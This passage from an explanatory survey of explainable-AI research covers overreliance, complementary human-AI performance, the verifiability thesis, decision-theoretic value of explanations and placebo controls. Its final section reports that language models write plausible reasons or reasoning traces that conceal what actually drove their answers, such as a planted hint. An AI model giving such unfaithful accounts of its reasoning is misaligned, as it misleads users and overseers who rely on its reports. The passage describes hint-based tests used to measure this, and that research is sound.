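This measure does not penalize a user who picks the other of two equally good moves. When the team compared two versions of the explanations on 17 predictions, they saw noticeable differences on six using this measure, but on only one when they scored answers as simply right or wrong.

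Both objections are correct, so prediction cannot be the definition of understanding, but it can still be good evidence of understanding. The clerk with the formula doesn't know the reasons behind the lender's policy but does know what the model does, which is what most users of an explanation want to know. The user with the wrong rule is a more serious problem, but researchers can expose the mistake by choosing test cases where the right rule and the likely wrong ones give different answers. When users fail the test, the result is harder to interpret, because someone who knew the rule might have failed too. Researchers need to rule this out before concluding that the explanation didn't work.

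Which ability to test also depends on what the user needs to do. An auditor must be able to state the rule, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor who can predict a system's advice may still miss its mistakes. To test its letters to refused loan applicants, a lender could send volunteers sample letters, some with a wrong debt figure, and count how many notice the error. It could then ask whether a debt of 1.5 would have been low enough, and whether a neighbour with the same debt would get the loan. The right answer to the second question is "I can't tell", because the letter does not mention the neighbour's income.

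## Reliance: do users follow good advice and reject bad advice?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A loan officer who understands the lender's model, for example, still has to decide for each applicant whether to follow its recommendation. Designers add explanations hoping that people will accept the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

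Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. A doctor might distrust a system but follow its advice because there is no time to check, or trust it but overrule it because the patient has mentioned information the system wasn't given.

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice is right:

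| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that users follow. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together make better decisions than either does alone. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, keeping the person involved doesn't improve accuracy, although there may be legal or ethical reasons to do so.

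Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them. Users accept 70% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong, so they follow 56 of the 80 right answers and reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so they get 62 questions right. Now suppose an explanation makes the advice more persuasive, and users accept 90% of it, right or wrong. They follow 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so they get 74 right. Their score has risen by 12 percentage points, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Overreliance, the share of wrong advice they accept, has risen from 70% to 90%, and they still score below the 80 that the AI would have scored alone.

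To be more accurate than the AI, users must correct more mistakes than they introduce. If the AI is right 80 times in 100 and users reject 10% of its right advice, they lose 8 correct answers, so they have to correct more than 8 of its 20 mistakes. This gets harder as the AI improves. If it is right 95 times in 100, rejecting 10% of its right advice loses 9.5 correct answers on average, which is more than users could gain by correcting all 5 mistakes.

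*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose the AI expects two loan applicants with identical records to repay, but one repays and the other defaults. By the table's definitions, an officer who approved both loans relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when users follow the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer, but researchers then have to estimate whether the AI or the user was likely to do better. The outcome-based definition is good enough for comparing explanations over many cases, because bad luck should affect every group about equally.

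Their other example shows that appropriate reliance does not guarantee good decisions. An AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. The first person is right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the AI, while the second is right 50% of the time alone and 55% with the AI. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the second person still makes far more mistakes.

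### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Much of the early evidence for explanations resembled the example of the 100 questions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which explanations improved people's performance, but the AI alone would have done better. In one, people identified deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

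Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which left room for each to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted phrases chosen by the method LIME or by a human expert. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert. Each group had about 100 people, who learned after every question whether they had been right.

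On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88%. In all three tasks, every group with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone, but no kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence.

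A confidence score is a strong competitor to explanations because 7 of the AI's 8 errors on 50 beer reviews were in the half where it was less confident. Someone who accepted all its answers in the more confident half would get 24 of 25 right. If they judged the other 25 reviews themselves with the usual human accuracy of 82%, they would get about 20.5 right, for a total of 89%. This assumes that people found those reviews no harder than the rest, but it shows how users could reach the observed result without any explanation. Other researchers have since reanalysed the experiment with decision theory to estimate how much its explanations could have helped.

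The averages also combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the answer was wrong. On book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books and so learned to be wary of it.

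The team also tried giving reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Rejecting uncertain advice more often was not enough, because the AI was right about 18 of 25 beer reviews even in the half where it was less confident. Explanations by human experts did not improve accuracy either, although more people found them useful (53%, compared with 38% for the AI's own highlights on beer reviews).

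The participants were online workers doing tasks that need little training, so the result may not hold for doctors or judges. But it shows that a study of explanations should include a group that sees only the AI's answer and confidence.

### Forward simulation and real decisions

Forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, is easier than testing real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues checked whether it gives the same results in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time, and it explained half its answers with four pictures of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

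In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task:** trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
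| **Proxy task:** preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Proxy task:** predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Real task:** trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| **Real task:** preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| **Real task:** right when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| **Real task:** right when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred lists of ingredients to similar meals and trusted them more, although the lists led them to follow more wrong advice. On a question with only two possible answers, they followed 52% of the wrong advice with lists of ingredients and 37% with similar meals. The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

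Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. They found a hint of this when 11 people thought aloud during the real task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

The case against relying on preference and trust ratings is strong, because the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions. It is weaker against forward simulation, which showed no difference between the explanations, because overall accuracy in the real task was also nearly the same. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the figures in the table give about 74% for similar meals and 73% for lists of ingredients. Forward simulation missed a difference that appeared only when the advice was wrong, which is still a serious omission when evaluating a system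 meant to give advice.

### Making users think first

If people skip explanations to save effort, designers can try to make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

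In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced to think |
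|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy, because while people rejected more bad advice, they also seem to have rejected more good advice. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the figures imply that accuracy on the meals where it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

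The study also shows why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. People who trusted the AI more followed its wrong ingredient choices more often, but they did not follow its right choices significantly more often. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that makes the AI's mistakes hardest to notice.

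### Making advice easier to check

*To Trust or to Think* made it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip the explanation and follow the AI.

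They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. To explain its answer, the AI highlighted a path on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

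In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes, and half saw the paths. The paths did not noticeably change overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones, which take a lot of effort to solve unaided, the paths reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The team had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.

Another study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took more effort to follow. Overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When 114 people earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent, they followed wrong advice less often.

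The lowest figure came from a path that turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. This result has limited practical use because a program that can colour the path correctly has already detected the mistake and could withhold the answer. The ordinary highlighted paths are a better guide to what an explanation can do, but they reveal mistakes more reliably than most real explanations, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error.

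### The verifiability thesis

Fok and Weld generalise from cases like the maze. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do better than both the AI and themselves, users must be able to tell right advice from wrong in individual cases.
2. An explanation helps them do this only if it lets them check the answer with less effort than solving the problem alone.
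3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely settles whether the answer is right.
4. Most explanations therefore do not produce complementary performance.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, for which Fok and Weld give two reasons. First, a model can make a mistake for reasons that look sensible. In their example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to say that the film was terrible. Second, a model can be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even a user who realizes that the answer could still be right has to solve the problem from scratch.

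The same kind of highlighting works well when the highlighted text settles the question. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence with his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer at a glance.

An explanation can also let the user verify only part of an answer. A maze path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning failed, but another path may still lead to the same exit. If the question were which of three exits is closest, one highlighted path would help little, because the user would have to find the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would produce complementary performance.

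In the loan example, the attribution can expose the double-counted debt, but no explanation can verify that an applicant will repay, because nobody knows that yet. The same is true of predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, a task researchers have often used to test explanations.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the team of person and AI did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In 5, including the mazes and several kinds of question answering, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the team outperformed both. In the other 3, the team outperformed both even though the explanations did not allow verification, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

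This pattern has other possible causes. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, and the successful experiments differed from the rest in other ways. In many of the failures, the AI was also far more accurate than people, so people had little to correct. Results on quiz questions are mixed. Bansal and colleagues list a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among those without complementary performance, because the AI outperformed top players, but Fok and Weld count a quiz experiment by the same two researchers among their five successes.

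The comparison of highlighted paths with written directions supports the thesis better, because both gave the same information and differed only in how much effort they took to check. But the comparison covers only overreliance in a single artificial task, so the thesis is well supported but not yet established.

A developer can use the thesis to make predictions before running an experiment, even though it may seem too obvious to test that people decide better when they can check the answer. If users can't tell from an explanation whether the answer is right, the developer should not expect the explanation to help them make individual decisions, however clear or faithful it is.

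On this view, faithfulness matters little. If an AI guessed the right exit from a maze and another program then drew a valid path to it, the path would prove the answer correct even though it doesn't show how the AI found it. The complete weights of a large model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but it is almost impossible to check an answer with them. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may teach users over time what an AI can do, and that developers and auditors need them for other purposes.

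### Results pooled across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size is one measured difference, and an experiment with several groups or measures can contribute more than one. To compare different measures, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

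People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, complementary performance will become rarer in tasks where AI systems overtake people, unless people find a new way to detect the AI's remaining mistakes.

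Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) report a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. As of 26 October 2026, across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This loss shrank to −0.20 when the team excluded eight experiments with unusual results. So more capable AI has not removed the problem, at least on average. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although this finding was exploratory.

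The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should give them less attention. That advice goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could hide a modest effect. It also pooled all kinds of explanation. If Fok and Weld are right, a few verifiable explanations could help a great deal while the average effect stayed close to zero.

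In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI's advice came with explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that the analysis cannot establish causes. Even if explanations caused the larger gains, users may not have become better at judging advice. In the example of the 100 questions, a merely persuasive explanation raised accuracy from 62% to 74% because the AI was right more often than its users. To rule this out, researchers have to report how often users followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, with and without the explanation.

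## How much could an explanation improve a decision?

When an experiment finds that explanations did not improve people's decisions, the explanations may have been poor, people may have ignored them, or the task may have left the explanations nothing to add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes first calculating how much better the decision could get. It treats an explanation as information and values it by how much it improves a specified decision. A revised version (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

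### Stating the decision

Under this framework, researchers have to specify four things before they test an explanation:

- **States:** the possible facts on which the right choice depends.
- **Actions:** the options open to the decision maker.
- **Utility:** a score for each combination of action and state.
- **Signals:** what the decision maker sees, such as the features of the case, the AI's prediction and an explanation.

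They also need data on how often each signal occurs together with each state.

The main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, with these utilities:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy** | 1 | 0 |
| **No biopsy** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The next step is to imagine an ideal agent that knows how often each combination of signal and state occurs, calculates probabilities without error, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. With these utilities, it orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

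Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without any information about individual patients, the ideal agent must treat them all alike. It would score 0.4 on average by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so its baseline is 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray sorts patients into two equal groups, in which 74% and 6% have the disease. The agent orders biopsies only for the first group:

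score with the X-ray = ½ × 0.74 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.62

The X-ray is therefore worth 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12.

Hullman and colleagues obtained about the same value, 0.12 or roughly a quarter of the baseline, from real chest X-rays. They called the decision a biopsy, but the "disease" was heart dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests, and no doctor in the data was deciding whether to do a biopsy for it.

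The result also depends heavily on the utilities. In the 2025 version of the paper, the same decision scores 0 for a biopsy on a sick patient, −100 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and −10 for no biopsy. The ideal agent would then order a biopsy only if the probability of disease was above 90%. Neither group in the invented example has a probability that high, so the agent would never order a biopsy, and seeing the same X-ray would not improve its decision.

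### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Proposition 1 of the revised paper concerns explanations that a program computes from the features of a case and the AI's prediction, as most feature attributions are. If R is the ideal agent's expected score, then

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

An ideal agent can ignore the explanation, so having it cannot make the agent's decisions worse. It cannot make them better either, because the agent already has the features and prediction, which fully determine the explanation. Seeing the explanation therefore doesn't change the probability the agent assigns to disease. This is a case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that processing a signal cannot make it more useful for any decision. For the same reason, the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent that already has the features.

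In the maze experiment described earlier, an ideal agent would see the right exit immediately, so it would gain nothing from the highlighted path that saved people effort. Proposition 1 therefore implies that the value of explanations lies in helping people use information they already have.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of people who could benefit from an explanation. Some perceive the information imperfectly, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on an X-ray, and an explanation might make the relevant feature easier to see. Others estimate the probabilities correctly but choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry, and an explanation might help them judge whether to accept the AI's answer. Someone who doesn't know how the features relate to the disease couldn't use an explanation in either way and would have to be told directly how likely the AI is to be right.

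The proposition assumes that the decision maker has all the data used to compute the explanation. If a lender's program mistakenly doubles the figure for an applicant's debt but the loan officer's file contains the correct one, the attribution gives the officer new information. People may also know things that the AI does not, such as what a patient said that morning. Researchers can test for this by checking if the ideal agent does better when it sees people's own decisions as well as the features. If it does, they should use the higher score as the ceiling.

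### The three values of an explanation

The framework defines three quantities. In the table, the last column continues the invented biopsy example.

| Value | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Theoretic** | Ideal agent's score with the features, minus its score with no information | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| **Human-complementary** | Ideal agent's score with the features, minus its score when it sees only people's unaided decisions | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
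| **Behavioural** | People's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03 |

The name "theoretic value" is slightly misleading. An explanation cannot raise the ceiling, so a good heatmap and a useless one have the same theoretic value. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman therefore describes the ceiling as a property of the task, not the explanation method.

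To calculate the human-complementary value, researchers first collect people's decisions without the explanation. Suppose doctors recommend a biopsy for half the patients, and 60% of those patients have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest. An ideal agent that saw only the recommendations would follow them and score ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55. The remaining 0.07 is the value of the X-ray information that the doctors did not use.

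The behavioural value comes from a randomised experiment. If the explanation raises the doctors' score by 0.03, that is a quarter of the theoretic value but almost half of what was left to gain. The behavioural value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people start out below the baseline. Hullman and colleagues regard the second case as a sign of a badly designed task, because simply telling people how common the disease is might have helped them.

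In the real X-ray data, the human-complementary value was also about 0.12. This would mean that the radiologists' judgements contained almost none of the useful information, which is hard to believe. The researchers had reconstructed those judgements by applying a rule to written radiology reports, so the value may reflect the rule more than the radiologists.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before showing anyone an explanation. If the theoretic value is low, researchers should choose another task. If the human-complementary value is low, people already use most of the available information.

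Researchers can also use these ideas to design explanations. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests directing people's attention to information that the AI uses and they do not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested a similar idea by showing people how each feature affected the value of the information they were missing. People working with the AI improved more when they saw this alongside an ordinary Shapley explanation than when they saw the Shapley explanation alone or no explanation. This is better evidence for the framework than any calculation, because an explanation designed with the framework helped people.

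### Two experiments reanalysed

Hullman and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments and to an audit of a model's internal features. The first experiment comes from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Groups of 80 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. As mentioned earlier, the AI in this study was right 87% of the time, and people alone did no better than guessing.

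One group saw only the AI's answer. Other groups also saw either a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight in the model or two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw a heatmap of ten randomly chosen words.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, the comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with people who had the AI's help but no explanation.

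| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | all within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | all within −0.03 to 0.01 |

The framework offers a reason for the contrast. On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations scored only about 0.1 above guessing, or a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had a lot of room to improve. On the beer and book reviews, an ideal agent that already knew people's decisions would have learned almost nothing more from the explanations, except from the highlights for the AI's own answer on book reviews. Hullman and colleagues say the framework would have predicted the disappointing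 result before anyone ran the experiment.

That is plausible, but two experiments whose results were already known are a weak test of a prediction. The ceilings are also uncertain. Every review is different, so an ideal agent with complete data could memorise the right answer to each. To prevent this, the researchers sorted similar texts into clusters and kept only groupings that worked almost as well on reviews they had set aside. Even so, the rounded figures for hotel reviews imply a ceiling close to perfect accuracy, well above the AI's 87%. The participants also read the original reviews rather than the clusters, so the ceiling is not guaranteed to apply to them, according to the paper's appendix.

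### Random explanations as a control

In Lai and Tan's study, people who saw the heatmap were 10 percentage points more accurate than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw random words shaded were also 7 points more accurate. At most about 3 points can therefore be credited to the choice of words, and the intervals overlap so much that even this difference could be chance. Without the random shading as a comparison, the heatmap would have seemed to improve accuracy by the full 10 points.

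Random shading cannot guide a reader to the words that matter, so it must have worked in some other way. The likeliest is persuasion. Participants followed the AI's answer 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Someone who followed an AI with 87% accuracy 78.7% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would score

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71%

Participants scored 72.5% with the real heatmap. For the random heatmap, the same calculation gives 67%, and participants scored about 69%. Almost all the improvement could therefore have come from agreeing more often with an AI that was much better at the task. If the AI had been worse than its users, the same increase in agreement would have made them less accurate.

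Participants' agreement with the AI differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between the real and random heatmaps, and the real heatmap slightly improved their accuracy even when they could not see the AI's answer. But there is little sign that it helped them recognise bad advice. Participants followed right answers significantly more often than wrong ones with the random heatmap, but not with the real one. They also followed the AI more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

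This makes behavioural value hard to interpret. Hullman and colleagues attribute most of the potential benefit of explanations for the hotel reviews to "unlocking" information in the text. We cannot confirm this from the measured gain, because the gain would look the same if people had stopped reading and trusted the AI. A small eye-tracking result in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) points towards the second possibility. Explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check, without significantly changing how often they accepted the AI's advice.

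Shymanski and colleagues recommended placebo explanations as a baseline for measuring satisfaction, and the hotel reviews show that studies of decisions need this baseline too. Researchers can make a placebo heatmap by shading random regions, or a placebo written explanation by using the text from a different case, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did in *Quality Without Usefulness*. In that study, real explanations of energy forecasts led to no more correct answers than the mismatched ones. But the "users" were language models, so the result is weak evidence about people.

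A random control does not always change the conclusion. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with the AI's prediction. When a saliency map was added to the prediction, the average error was 8.0 years with the model's real map, 8.5 with a map from a deliberately flawed model, and 8.7 with a random map that highlighted the background. None of the maps made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone. People still rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.37 for the real ones.

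The random maps made people more accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews but not at estimating ages, perhaps because people feel able to judge a face. With the reviews, people were close to guessing, so they had little reason to discount a display that looked convincing.

### Must users be able to check the answer?

Hullman and colleagues reject the verifiability thesis that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let users check the AI's answer. They object that it accounts only for what an explanation reveals directly about the right answer. An explanation can also help by changing how people combine the AI's prediction with what they already know.

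For example, suppose an AI diagnoses chest X-rays with 80% accuracy and a doctor working alone has 70%. In three quarters of cases the heatmap highlights the lungs, and the AI is then right 90% of the time. In the rest it highlights the edge of the picture, and the AI is right only 50% of the time. If the doctor follows the AI in the first group and decides alone in the second, their accuracy is

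0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 85%

This assumes that the doctor finds both groups equally difficult. The doctor now does better than either the doctor or the AI could alone, without verifying any diagnosis. Even a general warning that the AI is unreliable, the same for every patient, could help by making doctors rely more on what their patients tell them.

Defenders of the thesis have two good replies. The first is that they never required complete proof. Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum, and say a path through 90% of a maze would still be useful because it makes the answer easier to check. They also accept that an explanation can expose a flaw, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. They could therefore count the doctor's heatmap as weak verification. But if anything that changes the odds counts as verification, the thesis amounts to little more than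 the claim that explanations help when they help people tell good advice from bad.

The second reply is stronger. Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, and the heatmaps for hotel reviews did not meet it, since people using them reached 72.5% and the AI alone reached 87%. The reanalysis therefore contains no counterexample. The X-ray example proves that complementary performance is possible without verification, but Fok and Weld claim that it rarely happens in experiments, and the evidence they collected still supports that.

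### Decisions that are hard to score

The framework needs a known correct answer for each case, and in many real decisions nobody learns it. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If a doctor decides against a biopsy, a disease may remain undetected. Researchers can avoid the problem by using old cases with known outcomes, but these may differ from the cases people find difficult.

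It also needs an agreed utility. Doctors may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients, and an applicant and a lender want different things. Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for every threshold at which a decision maker might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest result. This test is so strict that it gives zero for any signal that leaves some doubt about every patient, including the invented X-ray, which changes no decision when the threshold is 90%. Reporting the value at each plausible threshold would be more useful.

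Explanations for the people a decision affects are even harder to score. The 2025 version of the paper includes an applicant who wants to turn a refusal into an approval, and scores the applicant by how close they get to the desired prediction. This score ignores how much the applicant has to change. In the loan example, an applicant who pays off the whole debt of 2 and one who pays off just over a third of it would both be approved and get the same score.

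The framework fits less well when people use an explanation to contest a decision. Researchers can count how many people notice a wrong debt figure, but a customer may be entitled to reasons even when the lender made no mistake. The customer and the lender may also disagree about whether a refusal was unfair, so researchers have no correct answer to score against until a court decides.

Readers of Hullman's blog post raised similar objections. One pointed out that radiologists who are responsible for their decisions may reasonably avoid an AI they cannot review, however accurate it is. Explanations could then be useful because they make people willing to use the system. Another imagined an AI that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her expected regret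 would rise, but it would be odd to say the explanation had made her decision worse, since it told her something important to her that the score left out.

This last case recalls Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that people cannot write everything they care about into an objective. The framework is most reliable when the objective does capture everything they care about. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover decisions whose goals are stated wrongly or incompletely. But she thinks this does not excuse most vague research on explanations, because researchers struggle to state a clear goal even for tasks where one would be appropriate.

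## Are language models' accounts of themselves faithful?

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from a separate program that has to query the model or look inside it. A language model can write its own explanation, and it can make one fluent and plausible as easily as it writes any other text. Its training data includes a huge amount of writing in which people give reasons, so it can produce a sensible reason for almost any answer, including one it never gave. If the lender used a language model that marked down older applicants, the model could still write "Your debt is too high for your income" in the refusal letter.

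Such a letter may be accurate, because the model can draw on the same information that produced its answer. But the way the model writes the letter doesn't guarantee that it's accurate, so researchers have to test whether the model's accounts are faithful.

### Explanations, traces and summaries

A self-explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, so at best it is an accurate report of how the model produced it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and each new word depends on the words already written, so the trace can help to produce the answer. This makes it a better candidate for a faithful explanation. But a model can also reach an answer early and then write a trace to justify it. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long traces, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

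Many users never see a full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what vendors offered in May 2026, according to their documentation. OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of traces. Anthropic offered the full text or a model-written summary, and some of its models showed neither by default. Google displayed the trace in a developer console. A summary can hardly disclose more than the trace it condenses, so the results below, which come from traces and answers, probably overstate how much is disclosed to people who see only summaries.

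### Planting a hint

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues slipped biases into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that these biases systematically shifted the models' answers, although the traces never mentioned them. Researchers have since turned the idea into a standard test. Here is an invented example:

1. Ask the model which metal conducts heat best: silver, copper, gold or aluminium. It answers silver, which is right.
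2. Ask again, but add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is copper."
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace says that the hint played a part.

Suppose the model switches to copper, and the reason given in its trace is that manufacturers use copper in pans because it conducts heat well. That is true, but it was also true when the model first chose silver. The hint was the only change to the prompt, and the trace doesn't mention it, so the trace is unfaithful by this test.

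Suppose the model answers 100 such questions, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces. Its disclosure rate is 10/40 = 25%. The other 60 questions are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer. Some of the 40 switches may also be accidental, since almost any added sentence can change a close decision. If an irrelevant sentence caused the same switch on 4 questions, only about 36 switches were due to the hint, and the rate would be closer to 10/36 = 28%.

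### How often models disclose hints

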